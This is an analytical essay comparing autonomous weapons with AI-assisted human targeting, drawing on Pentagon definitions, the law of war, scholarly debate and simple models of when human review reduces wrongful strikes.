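# Does better machine perception favor autonomous weapons or AI-assisted human targeting?

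## What are autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. AI decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people, who decide whether to attack. Both can use machine perception, which detects, classifies and tracks objects or people from sensor data. Advocates of autonomous weapons often argue that machines will come to identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, but an army can also give its soldiers the same machine perception.

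Suppose a brigade wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher that is firing on its positions from farmland around a village. In one version of the attack, the staff load a profile of that launcher model into a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. They set a search area and a time limit, then launch the drone. An hour later, its software matches a vehicle beside a barn to the profile, and the drone dives into the vehicle without anyone in the brigade having looked at it first.

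In the other version, the same software analyzes video from an unarmed reconnaissance drone. It marks the vehicle beside the barn as a probable launcher and puts it at the top of a list displayed in the command post. An intelligence analyst compares the image with photographs from the day before, a legal adviser asks who lives in the farmhouse, and the commander decides whether to order artillery fire. A person or staff who decides with the software's help is an AI-assisted human, and one who decides without it is an unaided human.

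### Where the definitions draw the line

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means using force against it. The document is the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

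A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. It may also have terminal guidance, onboard software that steers it to its target through the last part of its flight. The operator still decides which targets to attack, so better perception does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

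Under the same definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The brigade's munition is therefore an autonomous weapon, because it searches for any launcher of one model. If an operator had picked out the vehicle beside the barn and sent the munition after it, the attack would have been semi-autonomous, even with the same hardware and software. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a less clear case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for tanks one by one under the original order.

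The directive's wording may soon change. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. Congress is also considering rules of its own.

The directive applies to weapon systems and does not define decision support. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two kinds of system. It describes decision support systems as computerized tools that provide information to assist decisions. These tools may describe a situation, for instance by filtering reports and flagging the relevant ones. They may also forecast enemy movements, recommend a course of action, or nominate a target. The paper's definition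 of an autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which execute targeting decisions, from decision support systems, which inform them.

Neither definition of an autonomous weapon requires AI. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, with no further decision by the soldier who laid it. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines for this reason, though the Pentagon's directive excludes them. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. An operating radar emits a signal that a fairly simple receiver can recognize, but a truck under a tree or a man with a rifle in a crowd does not. Modern machine learning matters to this debate mainly because it extends autonomous attack to such targets, in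 places where civilians are also present.

### In the loop and on the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. A system has a human in the loop if someone must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it attacks unless someone stops it. In-the-loop control corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. On-the-loop control is closest to what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. An on-the-loop weapon is still autonomous because it can strike without human action.

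Some weapons have no human involved once they are in flight. In February 2025, Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets on its own, even where radio control is impossible.

The same weapon can also operate under different degrees of human control at different times. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on each target. Policy and operating procedure, more than engineering, keep the Altius semi-autonomous. The American Patriot air-defense missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire on a target the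 system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires on its own.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces treat targeting as a cycle of setting objectives, developing targets, attacking them and assessing the result, while public argument about autonomous weapons tends to focus on the attack. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into four phases of this targeting cycle and place each kind of system within them.

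| Phase | What people do in it | AI decision support | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Commanders set the objectives of the targeting effort | Mostly an aspiration so far | No role |
| 2. Target identification | Staffs build target lists and choose the means of attack | Nominates and ranks targets, helps plan attacks | No role |
| 3. Mission execution | Forces find the target and attack it | Tracks targets, compares courses of action | Finds, selects and attacks targets |
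| 4. Assessment | Staffs judge what the attack achieved | Helps estimate the damage | No role |

The phases overlap in practice, and staffs often return to an earlier one. Doctrines also divide the work differently. NATO's has six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes the early ones in detail, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. A commander first turns political guidance into military objectives. Staffs then analyze, vet, validate, nominate and prioritize targets before anyone matches a weapon to a target. SIPRI's second phase covers both the work on targets and the choice of weapon.

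Ekelhof concludes from this that target selection, which most participants in the debate treat as something a weapon does, happens in several phases and need not be directly linked to firing a weapon. She estimates that intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is even approximately right, most opportunities to use machine perception arise before any weapon is in the air, when an autonomous weapon cannot use them. The weapon still acts on the results of that earlier work. Someone chose the launcher model, the search area and the time limit for the brigade's munition, and the munition applied those general choices to one particular vehicle.

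### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs both versions of the attack. Whether a strike is lawful depends on three of its rules, which appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross also lists them as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

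The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A rocket launcher is a lawful target, but a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes is not, even if the pipes look like launch tubes from above.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose the vehicle really is a launcher, but its crew has parked it right beside a crowded clinic. Destroying one launcher may not justify the deaths the commander should expect inside. Even perfect identification of the vehicle would not settle whether the attack is proportionate, because the rule also requires a value judgment.

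The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target proves unlawful. If the brigade can send a drone for a second look, or wait until the launcher drives onto an empty road, the rule may require it to do so.

People make these judgments at different times with the two kinds of system. With an autonomous weapon, they must make them before activation, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that in a changing environment, or over a long mission, the judgment may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. For example, a family may reach the barn forty minutes after launch. With decision support, a person makes the judgment close to the time of attack, but it is an open question how far that person may rely on the software's output. In both cases, people remain legally responsible and cannot transfer that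 responsibility to a machine.

### How a false identification becomes harm

If the software mistakes the truck with the pipes beside the barn for a target, the drone in the first version dives and kills the driver. Blanchard and Bruun call this a direct risk, because no human decision comes between the false identification and the attack. Protection has to come from limits that people set in advance on the types of target, the area and the duration, or from a supervisor who stops the weapon in time. In the second version the risk is indirect. The truck appears on a screen with the wrong label, and the driver dies only if someone believes the label and acts on it. Protection depends on whether the people at the screen can challenge, correct or disregard the label.

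The human decision in the second version gives the brigade a chance to prevent a wrong strike, which is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target. It can also lead to a missed target, which is a lawful target that someone rejects or that the force loses through delay. For example, the analyst may dismiss a real launcher as a truck, or the staff may deliberate until the launcher has driven away.

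A human decision does not reliably stop a false identification either, with or without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Because every source agreed, Ramos had no contradiction to notice. Ramos thinks that AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision. This is one officer's memory of one engagement, but it illustrates how a conscientious person can fail to catch an error.

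Decision support can make that passage easier. The software determines which vehicles the analyst sees and in what order, so it influences the decision before anyone consciously makes it. It also lets staff handle more targets in an hour, which leaves them less time to learn about each. They may also accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, discusses these dangers in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In the introduction, the interviewer describes the real risk as less "killer drones" than generals who trust their dashboards too much.

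Under enough of this pressure, the practical difference between the two kinds of system disappears. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support can become a de facto autonomous weapon when the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends. If the brigade's commander approves every entry on the list within seconds and never opens the image, the driver of the truck is no safer than under the circling drone. Connecting the software to fire control can bring a system closer to autonomy, and in some experimental programs the connected software can cue a weapon automatically for the user. A system's official category does not show whether it works as an autonomous weapon in practice. To find out, one would have to know how long the commander has for each target, what information the commander sees besides the software's label, and how often the commander rejects a recommendation.

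## Which humans should autonomous weapons be compared with?

The usual humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons compares them with soldiers who have no help from AI. It has four steps:

1. Soldiers attack the wrong people partly because of fear, anger, fatigue and biased judgment.
2. Machines need not have these weaknesses, and their perception will eventually be at least as good as a soldier's.
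3. Autonomous weapons will therefore cause fewer wrong strikes than soldiers do.
4. Armies may therefore use autonomous weapons, and perhaps ought to.

Autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers who have the same machine perception, because an army could give it to its soldiers. Even if autonomous weapons would cause fewer wrong strikes than soldiers without it, that would not show that they are better than AI-assisted human targeting.

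### Why defenders expect machines to do better

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, gives an early and detailed version of the argument. Arkin expected robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. Engineers can build it without anger, fear, or the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs. It can carry sensors that outperform human eyes and ears, and combine data from many sources before it fires. It could also monitor the soldiers around it and report violations.

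Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from the Surgeon General's 2006 report on American troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. The report covered misconduct and attitudes, so it supports the claim about anger better than any claim about accuracy.

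Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, draws on a large body of psychology in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) to argue that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Suppose a soldier comes upon children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. A calm soldier might work out what is happening. Heller then changes the soldier to a new recruit who may well shoot, having not slept for 36 hours and recently seen a close friend die, with fighting on all sides.

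The experiments Heller cites suggest how large such effects can be. In one, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering, and making the officers anxious almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20 percent. Experience may not help much, since veteran officers showed the same biases as trainees in a simulation of naval air defense. Heller concludes that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

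Some scholars doubt that killing without emotion would be more humane. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic point out, in an article that Tamkin describes in *Deep Dive*, that systematic killing has long been associated with some of history's worst episodes. Arkin shares part of this worry, describing how distance and technology already allow soldiers to kill without thinking of the dead as people.

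### The same perception with a person deciding

Most of the advantages Arkin lists do not require the machine to make the decision. If a radar can see through walls, an army can send its output to a soldier's screen. Software can combine many sources for an analyst. A robot that reports violations does not need a weapon. Freedom from self-preservation comes from having nobody on board, so a drone operator far from the fighting can also hold fire at no personal risk, as long as the radio link works. The exception is the machine's lack of fear, anger, fatigue and bias, because an assisted human keeps all of these to some degree.

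In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin compared robots with "soldiers of flesh and blood alone", which leaves out soldiers who have AI. He wanted such robots only to supplement human soldiers in narrow situations, and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. But he suggested that there might be a moral duty to use them if they outperformed soldiers. He likened this to a duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities, which he said Human Rights Watch had asserted. However, people choose the targets of precision-guided munitions, so the precedent supports better tools for human attackers at least as much as it supports autonomy.

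In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. This test is a reasonable minimum, but an army cannot use it to choose between autonomous weapons and AI-assisted human targeting. The rule of precautions may also demand more, because it requires armies to do whatever is feasible to spare civilians. Once AI-assisted staffs are feasible, a weapon that only matches the record of unaided soldiers may not satisfy that rule.

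### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks of the same kind in each of three ways.

| Who or what makes the attack decision | Wrong strikes per 100 attacks |
|---|---|
| Unaided human | 15 |
| AI-assisted human | 6 |
| Autonomous weapon | 5 |

Compared with unaided humans, the autonomous weapon prevents 10 wrong strikes. Compared with AI-assisted humans, it prevents one. If U, A and W stand for the wrong strikes of the unaided human, the assisted human and the weapon, then

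U − W = (U − A) + (A − W)

or 10 = 9 + 1. Nine of the ten wrong strikes disappear because someone improved the perception, and the army can have that benefit without giving up the human decision. Only the last term, A − W, counts in favor of autonomy. Since W cannot fall below zero, that term can never exceed A, the number of errors the assisted human still makes. Even a flawless weapon would prevent six more wrong strikes than the assisted human, not 15.

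The result depends on how well the assisted human does. If A were 12, autonomy would prevent seven wrong strikes, and the case for it would be much stronger. If A stayed at 6 but the weapon made 8 errors, it would make seven fewer than unaided soldiers but two more than the assisted staff. An advocate could then show that the weapon outperforms unaided soldiers while recommending the worse use of the technology.

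Better perception does not necessarily widen an autonomous weapon's lead over AI-assisted humans. If new software cut the weapon's errors from 5 to 2 and the assisted human's from 6 to 3, the weapon would still make only one fewer error than the assisted human. Its lead over unaided soldiers, who make 15 errors in this example, would grow from 10 to 13.

The example counts only wrong strikes, not missed targets, and assumes that the number of attacks stays the same, which may be unrealistic. If AI assistance allowed the staff to carry out 300 attacks in the time that 100 used to take, a rate of 6 wrong strikes per 100 would result in 18 wrong strikes, more than the original 15. An autonomous weapon that made more attacks possible would raise the same problem.

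### AI for protecting civilians

Several writers have rejected the choice between unaided soldiers and autonomous weapons. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), the roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed combining the best of human and computer abilities instead of giving computers control. He expected this combination to have "significantly greater humanitarian impact". In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo argues that the real question is how armed forces set up teams of people and machines. She cites a 2016 article by Paul Scharre, who calls humans versus automation a "false choice" in its subtitle.

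Human Rights Watch has a different objection to autonomous weapons, arguing in a passage Heller quotes that they would lack the "human qualities necessary to assess an individual’s intentions". That objection would be weaker if machines learned to judge intentions from behavior. The objection about the comparison would still apply, because the army could also give that ability to its staff.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) of CNA, an American research organization, make the most concrete proposal in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They note that debate has mostly concerned whether military AI would be indiscriminate, and ask instead, "How can we use AI to protect civilians from harm?" They propose software that alerts operators when people enter the target area, or when the scene has changed since the staff estimated the likely civilian harm. Other software would warn operators that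 the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they had been tracking, or point out a red cross or red crescent on a building.

These tools inform people and leave the decision to them. That makes sense when a tool detects a red cross, because the building may have lost its legal protection or the enemy may be misusing the symbol. But engineers could connect some of these warnings to an autonomous weapon, so that it breaks off an attack when an unexpected person comes into view. Civilian-protection software could therefore lower the error rates of both autonomous weapons and human targeting.

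The proposal draws on past cases of civilian harm. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years, each of which followed at least one of 12 pathways to harm. Lewis and Ilachinski also examined the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 and concluded that several of their tools might have helped to avert it. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general blamed the strike partly on a lack of high-resolution video. If so, better perception for the people in charge could have helped to prevent it. However, this judgment was made in hindsight and does not show how often operators under pressure would heed warnings from such tools.

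Lewis and Ilachinski do not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and they accept that some could comply with the law. But they report that they did not see militaries seeking tools to protect civilians. This weakens the comparison with assisted humans in practice, because an army that buys decision support mainly to find more targets may never have the assisted staff who make only 6 wrong strikes per 100 attacks.

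### Different kinds of assisted human

How much an assisted human improves on the machine depends on what the person does. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) distinguishes five levels of control.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
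| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks it | Unacceptable |

Sharkey argues that requiring a person's approval does not meet this standard, because of automation bias. He is also wary of ranked lists, because a hurried operator may simply take the top entry. The brigade in the earlier example uses such a list, with the suspected launcher at the top, so it meets his standard only if the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander have time to question the ranking.

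Bo goes further, citing reports that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, a system that nominates people for attack. She argues that the speed and scale of such a process create even more potential for error than autonomous weapons do. If she is right, some assisted humans would make more wrong strikes than the weapon in the worked example, and showing that an autonomous weapon does better than them would prove little. The fair comparison is with the best assisted arrangement that an army could realistically maintain in combat.

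### What assisted humans may still get wrong

In a 2023 article, Heller argues that people who supervise an AI keep nearly all the limitations of ordinary soldiers and acquire some new ones. They may trust the machine too much, or trust it too little and override good advice. They also struggle to stay alert while watching a screen and waiting for something to happen. Research on automation outside the military supports these concerns but does not settle how much they matter in targeting.

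His most striking example of too little trust is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but the operators ignored this and believed it was descending. Arkin uses the same case to show how people under stress distort evidence to fit what they expect. Under either explanation, accurate machine perception was available but did not prevent the wrong strike. The case does not show that Aegis would have held its fire if it had been in charge, since measuring an aircraft's altitude correctly is easier than recognizing an airliner.

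The Vincennes crew also believed they were in danger. An infantryman who enters a building with an AI display still has reason to fear for his life, and may fire before reading the display. Arkin's point about self-preservation still applies to him. It applies much less to an analyst in a distant command post, although analysts can be tired, angry or rushed too. Many of the experiments Heller relies on put people under the stresses of close combat, so they are a better guide to the infantryman's behavior than to the analyst's.

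Heller also replies that the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon do so before the fighting, when they can think slowly and carefully, while a person who must approve each strike decides in the middle of it. Sharkey starts from the same psychology of fast and slow thinking but concludes that armies should give operators enough time to deliberate. An early decision may be out of date by the time of the strike, while one made in the last few seconds may be too hasty to use the latest information well. Decision support can help with both problems by letting a staff do most of its thinking early and check for changes just before the attack, but only if the staff has the time and the communications link to make that check.

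### The dispute over accuracy

In 2025 the Harvard National Security Journal's online edition published responses to Heller's article, along with his reply. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced two of Heller's accuracy figures to companies that sell the technology. One was an object-recognition rate of 94.78 percent, from material by Malong Technologies. The other, a weapon-detection rate of nearly 95 percent, came from a Patriot One promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is good evidence of accuracy on a battlefield, where people hide, wear camouflage and try to fool sensors.

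Even a sound accuracy figure would need careful reading. Bo points out that a system must recognize what it should not attack as well as what it should. An area might contain 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are rocket launchers. Software that misclassifies 5 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles would find nine or ten launchers, but it would also mark about 50 other vehicles as launchers. A weapon that attacked every vehicle marked as a launcher would strike the wrong target more than 80 percent of the time.

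Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform humans "an article of faith". They also say that Heller, who complains about idealized soldiers, himself compares flawed humans with an ideal machine. Heller agreed that readers should be wary of corporate claims, but described his view as a prediction that could turn out to be false. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but that in close urban fighting this may take decades or never happen. In his view, a state that wants to use such a weapon must show that it meets the test. The critics are right that Heller's figures do not show that autonomous weapons are more accurate. But weaknesses in past systems do not refute a prediction about later ones, and one of the computer vision reviews that Schwarz and Renic cite dates from 2020.

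Bo calls the claim of superior accuracy "a dubious proposition" and adds that military secrecy leaves few statistics on human targeting errors, so it is unclear what rate a machine would have to beat. Heller answers that psychologists have learned a good deal about how people decide under stress, and that records exist of how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither provides a rate of wrong strikes for a whole targeting staff, with or without AI. So nobody can yet replace the invented 15, 6 and 5 with measured values for a real army, which is as much a problem for critics who favor assisted humans as it is for Heller.

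Heller concedes that decision support might help soldiers identify targets more accurately and so reduce civilian harm, and he regards this as an empirical question. But he adds that automation bias does damage only when the machine's advice is wrong, and that when the advice is right, the person is more likely to be the problem. He concludes that people should be in the loop if autonomous weapons are untrustworthy, but not otherwise.

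This treats trust as all or nothing. The weapon in the worked example is far more reliable than an unaided soldier, but it still strikes the wrong target five times in 100. A person would reduce the harm if they stopped more of those strikes than they added by mistake, for example by stopping three and adding one.

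## When can a human reviewer improve on an accurate machine?

A human reviewer who is less accurate than a targeting machine can still prevent wrong strikes. But as the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to stop and just as many chances to reject a good target. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, the person can improve simply by always following it, which raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from ethics and law. A small model shows when the benefit of preventing wrong strikes outweighs the harm of rejecting good targets.

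### A model of review

Suppose software nominates N targets, and a share f of them are wrong, so that attacking them would be a wrong strike. A reviewer examines every nomination and can reject it. The reviewer rejects a wrong nomination with probability c and a good one with probability r. Without review, the force attacks all N nominations and makes f × N wrong strikes. Review changes this in two ways:

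wrong strikes averted = f × c × N

missed targets added = (1 − f) × r × N

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 nominations, with a reviewer who rejects 5 percent of the good ones (r = 0.05). All the numbers are invented.

| Wrong nominations (f) | Share of them caught (c) | Wrong strikes averted | Missed targets added | Missed targets per wrong strike averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
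| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2 | 49.5 | about 25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the first two rows, but the better software leaves only 10 errors to find among 990 good targets. The reviewer therefore rejects eleven times as many good targets for each wrong strike averted. To restore the original ratio, a reviewer who still caught half the errors could reject only about one good target in 220, instead of one in 20. In the last row the reviewer catches fewer errors, as may happen when people who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one.

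The share f can be much higher than the error rate that a developer would normally report. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles that included 10 rocket launchers, software that misclassified 5 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles was wrong in more than 80 percent of its nominations. The reviewer in the first row would prevent about 25 wrong strikes in that example and wrongly reject about half a launcher on average. When real targets are rare, a reviewer can therefore greatly improve on software that classifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly.

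### Weighing wrong strikes against missed targets

Review reduces total harm if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. N appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves this condition:

f × c × (harm of a wrong strike) > (1 − f) × r × (harm of a missed target)

Review is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than (1 − f)r / (fc) times as much harm as a missed target. The last column of the table gives this factor. With f at 1 percent and c at 0.5, it is 9.9. If c falls to 0.2, it rises to about 25.

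Missing a target can also lead to deaths. If an analyst dismisses a real launcher as a truck, the launcher may later fire on the brigade or a town. Suppose that a wrong strike kills three civilians on average, and that one person dies for every five launchers missed. In the second row of the table, review would prevent 15 deaths but lead to about 10. In the third row, it would prevent only 6 and still lead to about 10, so a review meant to protect civilians would increase the total number of deaths.

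The harm of missing a target depends largely on whether the force gets another chance to attack it. If a launcher stays in view, the staff can look again and attack ten minutes later, so mistakenly rejecting it does little harm. If a missile is already on its way to a city, they have no second chance. A wrong strike is always irreversible. The two errors also differ legally, because a commander who lets a doubtful launcher go has not broken any of the three rules described earlier. The condition can therefore be used to compare harms, but not to decide whether an attack is lawful.

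### A veto compared with full override

The reviewer described so far can only veto targets. The force attacks a target only if the software nominates it and the reviewer approves it. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong strikes from fN to (1 − c)fN. Even a tired or biased reviewer cannot raise the number above fN, because the software would have caused every remaining wrong strike on its own.

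A person with full override can also order attacks on things the software rejected, which can add wrong strikes. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the general principle for organizations that choose among projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. If two evaluators each independently approve a given project with probability p, both approve it with probability p², and at least one approves it with probability 2p − p². The second probability is higher for both good and bad projects whenever the evaluators are fallible, so requiring two approvals lets through fewer bad projects but loses more good ones than requiring only one.

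The danger of full override grows with the number of harmless objects the software has rejected. Suppose the software examined 10,000 vehicles, nominated 1,000 and rejected 9,000, of which 8,950 were harmless. A person who reviewed all the rejections and ordered attacks on 1 percent of the harmless vehicles would add about 90 wrong strikes. If 1 percent of the nominations were wrong (f) and the same person caught half of those errors (c), the vetoes would avert five wrong strikes. To avoid adding wrong strikes overall, the person would have to misjudge fewer than about one in 1,800 of the rejected harmless vehicles. But limiting people to a veto would also give up the chance to recover some of the 50 real launchers that the software missed.

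The veto's guarantee depends on the software nominating the same targets with or without a reviewer. If the staff let it nominate more freely because a person will check, and wrong nominations rise from 10 to 20, a reviewer who catches half of them only brings the number back to 10. The guarantee also depends on circumstances staying the same during the review, and a family may reach the barn while the reviewer is studying the vehicle.

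A human reviewer who can veto strikes may save civilians even while making the human-machine team less accurate than the software alone. If 1 percent of the software's nominations are wrong, it makes 10 errors in 1,000 on its own. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves five wrong strikes but adds 49.5 missed targets, so accuracy falls from 99 percent to about 94.5 percent. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the software alone would score well above the team, even though the team made half as many wrong strikes.

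A defender of autonomy could reply that engineers can make the software itself more cautious. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that designers can set a machine learning model's balance between the two kinds of error, which is harder to do with people. Suppose the software marks 100 of its 1,000 nominations as doubtful, and these include eight of the ten wrong ones. There are then two ways to handle the doubtful group:

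- If the force drops all 100, it averts eight wrong strikes and misses 92 good targets, or 11.5 for each wrong strike averted.
- If a reviewer with c = 0.5 and r = 0.05 checks the 100, the force averts four wrong strikes and misses 4.6 good targets, or about 1.2 for each.

Dropping all 100 nominations is better than having the reviewer check them only if a wrong strike is more than about 22 times as bad as a missed target. Otherwise the reviewer does better, by separating good from bad among nominations that the software rates as equally doubtful. Rejecting half of them at random would also avert four wrong strikes, but would lose 46 good targets.

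### Independent information

The probability c applies only to harmless vehicles that the machine has mistaken for launchers. Their resemblance to launchers may also fool a person, so a test of how well analysts recognize ordinary trucks would probably overstate c.

Error consistency measures how far two judges, such as a person and a vision model, make the same mistakes. It is 0 if they err together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always err together. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those vision models usually see, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzed an earlier comparison of people with 52 neural networks on distorted photographs and confirmed that people's errors are more like other people's than like the models'.

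These values would make a large difference to c. Suppose the analyst and the software each mistake 10 percent of harmless vehicles for launchers. If their errors were independent, the analyst would catch 90 percent of the software's mistakes. If both have error rate e and their error consistency is k, then c = (1 − k)(1 − e), so the analyst would catch about 77 percent of the mistakes at a consistency of 0.15 and about 50 percent at 0.45. Two judges of the same picture tend to err together, but a second look still has some value. These measurements come from test images in which nobody used camouflage or decoys to deceive the judges.

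A second person might also help. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and a machine decide independently, with another person breaking the tie if they disagree. In the second row of the table, a rejection would then stand only if the second person agreed with it. If the two people erred independently, their rejections would avert 2.5 wrong strikes and cause about 2.5 missed targets, or about one missed target per wrong strike averted instead of 9.9. If they always made the same mistakes, the second person would change nothing. People tend to make similar mistakes, so the real benefit would be somewhere in between.

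A reviewer can add much more with evidence that the machine lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. When only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 percent. When both flag it from independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if the doctor and the AI rely on the same X-ray, the second opinion adds little. The arithmetic would be the same in a search for one launcher among 1,000 vehicles.

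Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, the share stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. A new sensor or a change in what people look at can alter it. They also model people who overlook the overlap, treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, and so count the same evidence twice. Even an informative AI can make these people's decisions worse than if they had no AI. If people do not learn to use the advice better, an improving AI working alone eventually outperforms the assisted person. This result does not carry over directly to a reviewer with a veto over wrong strikes, because the model penalizes errors in either direction equally and lets the person set the final answer freely.

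The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999 shows how little several reviewers can add when they share a source. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), then the director of central intelligence, told Congress that an intelligence officer had tried to locate a Yugoslav military supply headquarters with a method that gives only approximate positions. The officer picked out the embassy, about 300 meters from the real target. Reviewers then checked the coordinates against databases that still placed the embassy at its old address, some four miles away. Part of the check only compared the coordinates with what an analyst had already entered, which Tenet called a "circular process".

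The officer who came closest to preventing the strike had separate information. He had no responsibility for the target but heard of it by chance, and he remembered seeing years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. He called the task force in Naples three days before the bombing, but his warning did not reach anyone senior enough to stop it. Other officials also knew where the embassy was, but nobody had asked them. Asking them would have ruled out few good targets, because people who know a city's embassies have little reason to object to a real headquarters.

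This kind of error was also very rare. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Hamre said it was the only case he knew of, in all the American strike operations, in which a legitimate target had been placed in the wrong building. If such an error affected one target in 500, a general reviewer with c = 0.5 and r = 0.05 would lose about 50 good targets for each wrong strike averted. When errors are this rare, asking well-informed people a few specific questions may be more useful than another general review.

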